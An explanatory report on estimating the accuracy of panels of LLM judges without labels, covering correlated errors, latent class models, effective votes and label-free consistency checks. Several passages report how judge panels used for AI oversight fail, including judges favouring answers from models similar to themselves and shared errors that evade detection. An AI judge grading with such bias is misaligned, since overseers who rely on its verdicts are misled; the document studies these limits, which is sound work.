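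The result depends on the labels more than Weaver's original design does. Weaver's usual filter, which uses only how often a grader accepts, did not work here. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with one that keeps only programs that do well enough on the labelled examples, for instance those for which at least 75% of the accepted layouts are good. They also tried Weaver with language models judging the layouts directly, either from a picture or from a written list of the objects. Weaver then never beat majority voting, and for rooms it scored 0.26 and 0.25 where majority voting scored 0.35 and 0.49. There were only four judges, all of them poor, so weighting them could not help much.

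Weaver's equations allow only yes and no votes, so they don't specify how to handle abstentions. Zhang and colleagues' majority vote leaves them out. They can also be left out of Bayes' rule, like any other missing vote, unless abstaining is related to whether the answer is correct. In that case, abstention should count as a third possible vote with its own error rates.

Counting abstentions as rejections is easier but weakens the evidence from real rejections. Suppose a grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 when it votes, and it abstains at random on 30% of answers. A real no should multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11. If abstentions count as no, the sensitivity falls to 0.63 and the specificity rises to 0.93, so every no, real or not, multiplies the odds by 0.37 / 0.93 = 0.40. Lee and colleagues treated missing scores this way, setting them to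 the lowest mark. On Humanity's Last Exam, 8.6% of the scores were missing, mostly because of failed requests, refusals and answers that were too long for the grader.

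## What happens when graders make the same mistakes

The estimators described so far treat all agreement between graders as evidence of accuracy, so they overestimate the accuracy of two graders that tend to make the same mistakes.

### Two graders with correlated errors

Suppose three graders are each 70% accurate, with symmetric errors and balanced classes. Grader 3 errs independently, but the errors of graders 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5. With independent errors, graders 1 and 2 would both be right on 49% of answers and both wrong on 9%. The correlation adds 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 10.5 percentage points to each figure, making them 59.5% and 19.5%, so the two graders agree on 79% of answers instead of 58%.

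Someone without labels sees only the agreement rates: 79% for graders 1 and 2, and 58% for each of the other pairs. The average products of their votes are therefore 0.58, 0.16 and 0.16, and the formula for three symmetric graders gives

a₁² = a₂² = 0.58 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 0.58, so a₁ = a₂ = 0.762

a₃² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.58 = 0.044, so a₃ = 0.210.

Accuracy is (1 + a) / 2, so the estimates are 88%, 88% and 60.5%. Grader 3 looks worse than the others only because it doesn't share their mistakes. If graders 1 and 2 were copies of one model and always agreed, the estimates would be 100% for both of them and 58% for grader 3.

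The estimated accuracies give log-odds weights of 2.00, 2.00 and 0.43. When graders 1 and 2 agree and grader 3 dissents, the total is 2.00 + 2.00 − 0.43 = 3.57, or odds of about 36 to 1, which is 97% confidence that the pair is right. But the pair is actually right and grader 3 wrong on 0.595 × 0.3 = 17.85% of all answers, and the pair is wrong and grader 3 right on 0.195 × 0.7 = 13.65%. The pair is therefore right in 17.85 / 31.5 = 57% of these disagreements.

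| Votes | Share of answers | Claimed confidence | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 47.5% | 98.8% | 87.7% |
| 1 and 2 agree, 3 dissents | 31.5% | 97.3% | 56.7% |
| 1 and 2 disagree | 21.0% | 60.5% | 70.0% |

The weighted vote gives the same verdicts as a plain majority here and is right 74.2% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three independent graders. No other rule could do better with these votes, so the bad accuracy estimates make the confidence unreliable without making the verdicts less accurate.

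With a fourth grader, the wrong accuracy estimates can also lead to wrong verdicts. Suppose grader 4 is also 70% accurate and errs independently. If we take the median estimate over all groups of three, as Fu and colleagues suggest, the estimates are still 88% for graders 1 and 2, and the correct 70% for graders 3 and 4. When graders 1 and 2 give one verdict and graders 3 and 4 give the other, the weighted vote picks the verdict of graders 1 and 2 with 91% confidence, but graders 3 and 4 are right 64% of the time.

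The formulas for three medical tests also depend on conditional independence. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007) derives them explicitly and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when that assumption fails.

### When every grader responds to style

In a larger panel, comparing how often each pair of graders agrees can sometimes reveal a correlated pair, because its agreement is out of line with that of the other pairs. This comparison can't reveal a confounder that affects all the graders equally, because no pair stands out.

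Suppose that half the answers have a polished style. Style matches correctness on 70% of items, so 70% of the polished answers are correct and 30% of the others are. Every grader judges style instead of correctness, accepting 90% of polished answers and rejecting 90% of the others, and the graders make independent errors in recognizing style. A grader's true accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%.

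Any two graders agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of answers. The average product of their votes is 0.64, so the formula gives every grader an advantage of 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%, which is their accuracy at detecting style.

The table compares this case with one in which style and correctness always coincide, so that the graders really are 90% accurate. It shows the votes of three graders on 10,000 answers.

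| Yes votes | Answers | Correct, if style always matches | Correct, if style matches on 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,650 | 3,645 | 2,553 |
| 2 | 1,350 | 1,215 | 891 |
| 1 | 1,350 | 135 | 459 |
| 0 | 3,650 | 5 | 1,097 |

Without labels, only the second column is visible, and it is the same in both cases. The probability of any row of votes is

P(votes) = sum over both styles of P(style) × (one factor P(vote | style) for each grader).

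Correctness does not appear in this formula. The votes fit the independence model perfectly if style is treated as the true verdict. Any test that uses only the votes therefore gives the same results, on average, whether the graders are 90% or 66% accurate. Collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it.

Adding graders doesn't help either. A majority of three is right 68.9% of the time and a majority of nine 69.96%, and no panel of this kind can exceed 70%, because a large panel detects style almost perfectly. The fitted model predicts accuracies of 97.2% for three graders and 99.9% for nine. When nine graders all accept an answer, the odds under the model that it is correct are 9⁹ to one, or about 387 million to one, but the actual probability is 70%.

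This is a limit on identification, so even unlimited data wouldn't remove it. A user can estimate from the votes how well each grader tracks whatever the graders have in common, but can't tell whether that is correctness. The mirror-image solution is the extreme case, where the class matches the truth on 0% of items. A user can rule it out by assuming that most graders are better than chance. That assumption doesn't help in the style example, because every grader there is already better than chance. To find out whether the graders are tracking correctness, the user needs labels or outside knowledge about the graders.

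### The same problem in medical tests and surveys

Medical statisticians call these methods latent class models, after the hidden class that explains the agreement between tests. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, builds on a 1988 result by John Uebersax to show that when the hidden class is not the true one, the model's error rates are never higher than the true error rates. The result assumes that each test does no worse than chance at detecting the hidden class and that, once the hidden class is known, the true class gives no further information about the test results.

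The proof divides truly healthy people into those in the hidden "healthy" class and those in the hidden "diseased" class. The true false positive rate is a weighted average of the rates in these two groups. The model's estimate is only the rate in the hidden healthy class, which is the lower of the two. In the style example, the model's estimate is 10%, while the true rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34%.

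The second condition fails in the example with a correlated pair because grader 3's labels contain information about the truth that the hidden class does not. This is why the formula could underrate grader 3.

Spencer gives two real cases in which researchers could check the estimates. One uses Pepe and Janes's data on 666 people who took three hearing tests and a gold-standard test. The table compares the model's estimates with the measured values, in percent.

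| Test | Sensitivity: estimated | measured | Specificity: estimated | measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1 | 66.4 | 87.1 | 59.9 |
| 2 | 76.2 | 62.5 | 86.7 | 64.0 |
| 3 | 89.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 46.3 |

All six estimates are 14 to 27 percentage points too high. The estimated balanced accuracies are between 79% and 86%, but the true values are between 61% and 63%.

The other case is a survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates, who answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a bad grade. The model estimated that the first and third questions missed 2.1% and 1.2% of those who had received a D or an F. According to the university's records, they missed 26.2% and 25.0%. The published rates imply that about 60% of the graduates had received such a grade, but the model estimated about 45%. Graduates who hid or forgot a bad grade probably did so however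 the question was worded, so the model counted them as never having received one.

A model can include the dependence between tests, but the user has to choose the right kind of dependence. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) shows that a wrong choice can bias the estimated sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which one is right. NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, a summary of this research, calls competing models "nearly impossible to distinguish" in general. It also reports that, in Albert and Dodd's follow-up work, gold-standard results for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the choice of model.

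Some epidemiologists still consider the independence model better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, finds the model much better even when the tests are dependent. That can't hold for every kind of dependence. In the style example, treating grader 1 as the truth would put the other graders' accuracy at 82%, which is closer to the true 66% than the model's 90% is.

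### The effective number of votes

A common measure of shared errors starts from a table with one column per grader, containing 1 where the grader is wrong and 0 where it is right. Filling in this table requires labels. With k graders and an average correlation φ between pairs of columns, the effective number of votes is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. If the graders are independent and equally accurate, the variance of the share who are wrong on an item is proportional to 1/k. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (k − 1)φ, and n is the number of independent graders that would give the same variance. In the three-grader example, one pair has a correlation of 0.5 and the other two have zero, so the average correlation φ is 0.167 and the panel is equivalent to 2.25 independent graders. As a panel grows, n approaches 1/φ. The errors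 in the style example have a correlation of 0.60, so even a huge panel would be equivalent to only 1.67 independent graders.

The effective number of votes does not by itself give the panel's accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) predicts accuracy with a model in which each item has its own probability θ that a judge is right. Across items, θ follows a beta distribution with mean p, the judges' average accuracy, and parameters

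α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1.

Here ρ is the correlation between errors. When ρ is high, θ is close to 0 or 1 on most items, so nearly all the judges are right or nearly all are wrong. For judges with 70% accuracy and ρ = 0.39, the model gives a majority vote an accuracy of 72% with three judges and about 75% with an unlimited number. With only three independent judges of the same accuracy, a majority vote would reach 78%.

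The study tested this on juries of repeated votes from one model, and the predictions were within two percentage points of the observed accuracies. Votes from the Qwen3 models had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on LLMBar, a test of judges, so extra votes barely improved accuracy. The smallest model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with a majority of three and 48.2% with a majority of five. Mixing model families under the same prompt did not make the errors independent either.

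### Nine judges from seven families

Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* provides the most detailed measurement for a mixed panel. The nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from seven model families. On two data sets, MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each of these three data sets contributed 1,000 items, and each item's label was the majority view of 100 people. On a fourth data set, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses.

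The table gives accuracies in percent. The last column shows results from a simulation in which each judge keeps its own error rates at each of three levels of difficulty but votes independently.

| Data set | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority | Dawid–Skene | Best judge | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
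| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

On MNLI, the majority vote beat the best judge by 0.2 points, or two items. On the other sets, the best judge was 2.5 to 6.5 points ahead. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found much the same on seven panels that scored answers against written criteria, where the median of the judges' scores never clearly beat the best single judge. Finding the best judge requires labels, so without them it isn't an alternative to voting or taking the median.

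All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Independent judges of this quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but did not all choose the same wrong answer.

Shared difficulty explains only part of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what language models find difficult. Some of the "errors" are also debatable, since 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong were among the third of items on which people disagreed most. Still, on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes.

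Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%. Removing a judge improved the majority's accuracy in six of nine cases. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were highly correlated with those of Claude and GPT-4o.

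### Why weights added so little

Kohli also tried to use better weights to close the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if judges erred independently. Dawid–Skene and a vote weighted by each judge's measured accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap on any of the four sets. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that the gap comes from the correlation between judges, not the method of combining their votes.

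On MNLI, though, weights would have achieved little even with independent errors, because the judges' accuracies were so similar, ranging from 64.4% to 71.8%. With Ai and colleagues' weights for three options, the four best judges have a combined weight of 6.08 and the five worst have 6.77, so no smaller group of judges can outvote a larger one. The weights matter only for ties, which occurred on 11 of the 1,000 items.

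SNLI is better evidence of a real failure, because the best judge was 6.5 points ahead of the majority and following it more often could have helped. The accuracy-weighted vote was a weak attempt at this. Its weights were proportional to accuracy, so a judge with 84% accuracy counted only 1.2 times as much as one with 70%, compared with 1.5 times under the log-odds formula for three options. Dawid–Skene can assign much more unequal weights, but it scored 77.6%. It probably couldn't identify the best judge, because a judge who is right appears to be wrong when the others share a mistake.

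Weaver and FUSE achieved their gains on panels whose members differed far more in accuracy. Those panels had shared errors too, but equal weights gave poor graders as much influence as good ones, and reducing that influence helped. Correlated errors limit how accurate a panel can be, and the differences in accuracy among its graders determine how far an unweighted vote falls short of that limit.

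*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that differed widely in accuracy but often made the same mistakes. Their accuracies on 305 multiple-choice questions ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. On a typical question, the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A plain majority vote scored 84.3%, six points below the best model, although on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. The paper concludes that no method without labels could recover this lost accuracy, but it tested only the unweighted majority. Because the models' accuracies differed so much, weighting their votes might have recovered some of it.

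### Shared errors across providers

Users often try to avoid shared errors by choosing models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how well this works on two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's with 349 models and HELM with 71. For every pair of models, they looked at the questions that both got wrong. On HELM, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Comparing with random choice somewhat overstates how much the models' errors are related, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest, and even models with nothing in common would choose it more often.

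More accurate models shared more of their errors. On HELM, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models' agreement on errors is 13.5 points higher when both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, but only 2.2 points higher when they come from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same rise in accuracy adds 5.0 points, a shared company adds 6.6 and a shared architecture adds 7.6. Choosing models from different companies therefore helps, but much less when all the models are strong.

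Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Two yes-or-no graders with 70% accuracy would agree on 58% of answers by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5, which equals the correlation between their errors. Goel and colleagues' full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. They compared each of 130 models only with models from other developers, and still found that similarity rose with accuracy.

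They also found that judges favor models similar to themselves. Nine judges graded free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. The judges' scores correlated with similarity at 0.35 to 0.65, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A panel's error rates therefore depend on which model wrote the answers, and rates estimated on one model's answers may not hold for another's.

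If the company is a poor guide, the texts that models write may be a slightly better one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the responses of two models compress together. If C is the length of a compressed text, the distance between texts x and y is

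(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

If two texts each compress to 1,000 bytes and together to 1,600, the distance between them is 0.6. If the texts have nothing in common, it is about 1. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that they could predict from the same texts with their bytes shuffled, so that only differences in order and structure counted.

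Pairs with a greater distance shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after allowing for accuracy and differences in meaning. The average rank correlation was only −0.22, so distance leaves most of the variation in shared errors unexplained. Once distance was held fixed, greater differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors. When five models voted by majority, panels chosen for a high distance gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels. The method needs no labels, so it is an easy way to choose between otherwise similar panels, but it doesn't measure how much error the models in the chosen panel still share.

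### When agreement is a useful sign

People who don't estimate accuracies often still treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied this mainly for repeated samples from the same model. The study used 265,000 answers from models in the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers drawn per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition with answers from 0 to 999. The share of samples that gave the most common answer had a rank correlation of 0.20 to 0.59 with whether that answer was correct.

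Agreement was more informative on AIME, at 0.31 to 0.59, than on GPQA Diamond, at 0.20 to 0.38. This makes sense, since guesses rarely coincide when there are a thousand possible answers. Agreement was least informative for the largest model, GPT-4.1. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so high agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, high agreement was rarer, but the error rate was 28% when it occurred, compared with 42% overall.

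Agreement was a better guide in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026), though the headline result suggests otherwise. The paper tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions asked in several forms, for example with the options reordered or the text translated. Of the wrong answers, 60% were consistent across these forms, but so were about 90% of all answers. Based on the published counts, 5.8% of the consistent answers were wrong, compared with 33.7% of the inconsistent ones. A user who checks only the inconsistent answers will therefore examine a tenth of the total and find 40% of the errors.

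A second model catches fewer of the first model's errors than it would if their errors were independent. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 shared items, 3.5 times as many as Zhang, Gondara and Novikova expected from independent errors. Their baseline doesn't account for difficult questions, which would raise the number of shared errors even if the models had no particular bias in common.

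Models that agree with one another more than people do may be making the same mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models and two people classified school students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring sessions. The models agreed with one another more than the two people did, by 0.17 to 0.19 in kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the models' majority verdict had a kappa of only 0.57 with the final human labels, slightly below the best single model's 0.60.

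## Tests that need no labels

Several checks can show, without labels, that a panel's estimated accuracies are wrong, but none can confirm that they are right. Graders who all judge style instead of correctness, for example, pass any check that uses only votes. The checks are still worth running because many shared errors are less uniform and can be detected from the votes. The first checks need only the existing table of votes, while the later ones need more graders or extra questions.

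### Impossible solutions

The moment formulas can return accuracies that no grader could have. Suppose three graders are each 70% accurate, with symmetric errors and balanced classes. Grader 1 shares some errors with each of the other two (a correlation of about 0.4), while those two err independently of each other. Grader 1 then agrees with each of the others on 75% of answers, and they agree with each other on 58%. The average products of the votes are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.16, so

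a₁² = 0.50 × 0.50 / 0.16 = 1.56, and a₁ = 1.25,

which is an accuracy of 112.5%. With 1,000 answers, this estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. With 100 answers, the standard error would be about 15 points and the result would mean little.

Weaker correlations pass the test. If the two correlations were 0.2, grader 1's estimated accuracy would be 91%, which is 21 points too high but still possible. The panel with one correlated pair also passes, since its estimates of 88%, 88% and 60.5% are all plausible.

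*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) lists four ways the solution for three independent graders can fail. The equations may have no solution, or the solution may contain the square root of a negative number, values outside 0 to 1, or a root that doesn't simplify to a fraction. The last is a sign of dependence because every true rate on a finite set of answers is a ratio of whole numbers. But this sign is too sensitive to be useful, because real graders' errors are almost never exactly uncorrelated on a given set of answers. In one test on 1,000 synthetic items, the root did not simplify, yet all six estimated accuracies were within five percentage points of the true values.

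*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) applies the solution to two trios of classifiers that sorted 1,000 census records into two classes, with 400 records in the first class. For one trio, the estimated class balance was an imaginary number, which Corrada-Emmanuel attributes to correlated errors between the first two classifiers. The first classifier was also barely better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 55%, and near chance even a small correlation can turn a covariance negative. Majority voting would have put 582 records in the first class with no sign that anything was wrong, because its estimates are always shares of a count and so can't take impossible values. EM can't produce impossible values either.

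The other trio passed the test. The table compares its estimated accuracies with the true ones, in percent.

| Classifier | First class: true | estimated | Second class: true | estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 | 93.4 | 70.0 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 55.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 78.4 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 91.0 | 24.0 | 22.2 |

In this evaluation, the method overestimates the second classifier's accuracy on the first class by 24 points and puts 211 records in that class instead of 400, though the paper describes the evaluation as successful.

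Weak graders make such hidden errors larger. Corrada-Emmanuel shows that the error caused by a correlation between two graders is proportional to 1 / (sensitivity − acceptance rate) for the third grader. With class balance c and Youden index J, that difference equals (1 − c) × J, which shrinks to zero as the third grader approaches chance.

### Comparing overlapping groups of three

With three graders, the independence model has as many unknowns as equations, so it fits the votes exactly even if the model is wrong, unless the solution is impossible. A fourth grader adds more equations than unknowns, which makes a real test possible. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes such a test for social scientists who use several language models to label texts.

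The simplest version estimates each grader's accuracy from every group of three and compares the results. Take the panel in which graders 1 and 2 share errors with a correlation of 0.5, and add a fourth grader who errs independently. All four are 70% accurate. The estimates, in percent, are:

| Group | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Grader 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 88 | 88 | 60.5 | |
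| 1, 2, 4 | 88 | 88 | | 60.5 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 70 | | 70 | 70 |
| 2, 3, 4 | | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Grader 1 can't be both 88% and 70% accurate, so the independence model is wrong. With 1,000 answers, each estimate has a standard error of three to four points, so the 18-point gap is easy to detect. With 100 answers, the standard errors are 10 to 11 points, and a gap of that size could easily be chance.

We can't tell from the table which estimates are right. The groups that contain both graders 1 and 2 give different results from the groups that don't, but this doesn't prove that those two graders share errors. Every pattern of votes would have exactly the same frequency as before if graders 1 and 2 were 88% accurate and independent, while graders 3 and 4 were 60.5% accurate and shared errors with a correlation of 0.12. The test shows that some pair is dependent, but four graders are not enough to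 identify it.

A fifth grader, again independent and 70% accurate, makes the first explanation more likely. The first still requires only one dependent pair, while the second now requires three pairs, because graders 3, 4 and 5 must all share errors. This argument relies on simplicity and could be wrong if those three graders are versions of the same model.

FUSE measures dependence with a similar comparison, using third-order moments. Neither method detects a confounder, such as style, that affects all the graders equally.

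### Residual correlations and leaving graders out

In a larger panel, it is easier to fit one accuracy per grader and check how well the fitted accuracies predict how often each pair agrees. A pair's residual is its observed agreement rate minus the predicted rate. A large positive residual suggests that the two graders share errors.

Suppose the panel has six graders, all 70% accurate, and only graders 1 and 2 share errors. Most groups of three don't contain both of them, so the median estimate over all groups is the correct 70% for every grader. The model then predicts that each pair agrees on 58% of answers. Graders 1 and 2 actually agree on 79%, and every other pair on 58%, so only the dependent pair has a nonzero residual.

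In a panel of four, the residuals can point to the wrong pairs. The median estimates are then 88% for graders 1 and 2 and 70% for graders 3 and 4. These accuracies predict 79% agreement between graders 1 and 2, which matches the observed rate, so the dependent pair has no residual. They also predict that graders 1 and 3 agree on 65% of answers, but the two actually agree on 58%. All four pairs that combine grader 1 or 2 with grader 3 or 4 have this negative residual, although their errors are independent. The fit accounts for the shared errors of graders 1 and 2 by raising their estimated accuracies.

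Refitting the model without one grader at a time can reveal this problem. Removing grader 2 lowers the estimated accuracy of grader 1 from 88% to 70%, and removing grader 3 lowers that of grader 4 from 70% to 60.5%. If the model were correct, removing a grader would change the other estimates only by sampling error, which a user can gauge by repeating the fit on random resamples of the answers. When the estimates change by more than that, reporting their range is safer than reporting their average.

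Large panels can pass both checks if the dependence is uniform. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) models each judge's score as the sum of true quality, one error shared by all the judges, and independent noise. It estimates the size of the shared error by comparing the judges with at least two "anchors", other measures of the same quality. But if the judges share another error, for example because they were built on the same base model, the estimator attributes it to the wrong source. According to the paper, this is the most common failure in practice, and the single-error assumption is "load-bearing and untestable".

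### What counting alone can rule out

Some conclusions hold no matter how the graders' errors are related. Whenever two graders disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least their rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 26% of answers, at least one of them has an error rate of 13% or more.

The number of answers that a grader accepts also limits its possible grades. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives an example in which a grader accepts four of ten answers and rejects six. If the grader is right about three acceptances and one rejection, the total number of correct answers cannot be seven, because three accepted answers and five rejected ones would be correct, which makes eight. Before we see any votes, there are 286 possible combinations of how many answers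 are correct and how many correct and incorrect answers the grader judges correctly. Only 35 of them are consistent with four acceptances and six rejections.

Such limits become a test when the user sets a minimum standard. Suppose every grader must be right on more than half of the correct answers and more than half of the incorrect ones. If K of the Q answers are correct, a grader who meets the standard accepts more than K / 2 answers. It also accepts fewer than K + (Q − K) / 2, because it can accept at most all the correct answers and less than half of the incorrect ones. A grader who accepts m answers can therefore meet the standard only if

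2m − Q < K < 2m.

If grader A accepts eight of ten answers and grader B accepts three, A meets the standard only if more than six answers are correct, and B only if fewer than six are. Both can't be true, so at least one grader must fall short. This is a logical alarm, and it can't be a false alarm provided that every answer is either correct or incorrect. But with this standard, it goes off only when two graders' acceptance rates differ by about 50 percentage points or more.

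*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) reports such a case among real language models. Claude Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo graded 281 answers by another model, PaLM 2, to arithmetic problems. Mistral marked 27 answers as incorrect, while GPT-4 Turbo marked 234. The same inequality applies to incorrect answers. Mistral could meet the standard only if fewer than 54 answers were incorrect, and GPT-4 Turbo only if more than 187 were. These ranges don't overlap, so the alarm went off. Claude marked 146 as incorrect, so it and either of the other models could both meet the standard.

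The labels show that 237 answers were incorrect. Mistral caught only 26 of them (11%), so it missed the standard. GPT-4 Turbo caught 89% but accepted only 21 of the 44 correct answers (48%), so it narrowly missed the standard too. Claude met it, catching 57% of the incorrect answers and accepting 77% of the correct ones. The alarm alone was not enough to identify which grader was at fault, but anyone who knew that PaLM 2 got at least a fifth of the problems wrong could have concluded that Mistral fell short.

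The method also works with more than two categories. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, applies it to 25 comparisons from the benchmark MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 and by the benchmark's authors. A grader can prefer either response or declare a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel calculates that the two graders' totals trigger the alarm for any required accuracy above 46%. GPT-4's actual accuracy on ties was about 14%, so the worst result can be far below the threshold.

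These alarms use only each grader's totals, so two graders who each accept half the answers will never trigger them, even if they disagree on every answer. Counting how often the graders agree on individual answers detects such cases. If two graders always disagree, exactly one of them is right about each correct answer, so they can't both be right about more than half of the correct answers.

Graders who always agree never trigger a logical alarm, because they could all be perfect. The user has to add an assumption to get useful limits. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops conditional independence and adds restrictions such as a minimum accuracy for a particular model. For example, if a grader accepts 60% of answers and is wrong on at most 10% of all answers, then between 50% and 70% of the answers must be correct. This range is only as reliable as the assumed accuracy.

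### Contradictions between a claim and its complement

By asking graders extra questions, a user can detect some shared errors that the original votes do not reveal. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ask two graders about a claim and, separately, about its complement, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true.

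A grader that accepts both claims must be wrong about the false one. If both graders accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. Gorbett and colleagues call this a false agreement. Each pair contains exactly one false claim, so the number of pairs equals the number of false claims, and

share of pairs on which both graders accept both claims ≤ share of false claims that both graders accept.

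The left-hand side is the consistency floor, which can be counted without labels. In Gorbett and colleagues' example, two graders judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so the rate of false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both graders also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6% and the other 4 shared errors go undetected.

In those four pairs, at least one grader accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. Two graders who both believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia will accept that claim and reject its negation. Their votes are consistent and look just like those of two graders who are right. For any pair on which the graders do not both accept both claims, we could choose the true claim so that no false agreement occurs. The floor is therefore the best lower limit we can get from the votes without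 further assumptions.

The best upper limit is the share of pairs in which both graders accept at least one of the same claims, which is usually very loose. If the example had 80 such pairs, we could conclude from the votes only that the rate of false agreement is between 6% and 80%. We could also conclude that at least 6 of the 80 jointly accepted claims, or 7.5%, are false.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five data sets. They could construct complements without labels for four of these: Geometry of Truth (simple factual statements), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), RTE (whether one text follows from another), and IMDB (whether a film review is positive). The models answered yes or no without reasoning first. Gorbett and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a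 model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

The table shows what percentage of all false agreements the floor detected.

| Source of the verdict | Geometry of Truth | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 98 | 74 | 71 | 85 |
| Model's answer, stricter threshold | 78 | 33 | 30 | 45 |
| Probe | 77 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

The first row looks impressive mainly because the models tended to say yes to everything, which produces many contradictions. In the second row, Gorbett and colleagues raised the threshold for a yes until each model accepted claims as often as its probe did. The floor then missed most false agreements on three of the four data sets. The probes in the last row were trained on both claims in each pair, so they seldom contradicted themselves. On BoolQ, 73% of the probes' false agreements occurred when both probes flipped the pair. The floor can therefore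 fall because graders become more consistent, even if they are no more accurate.

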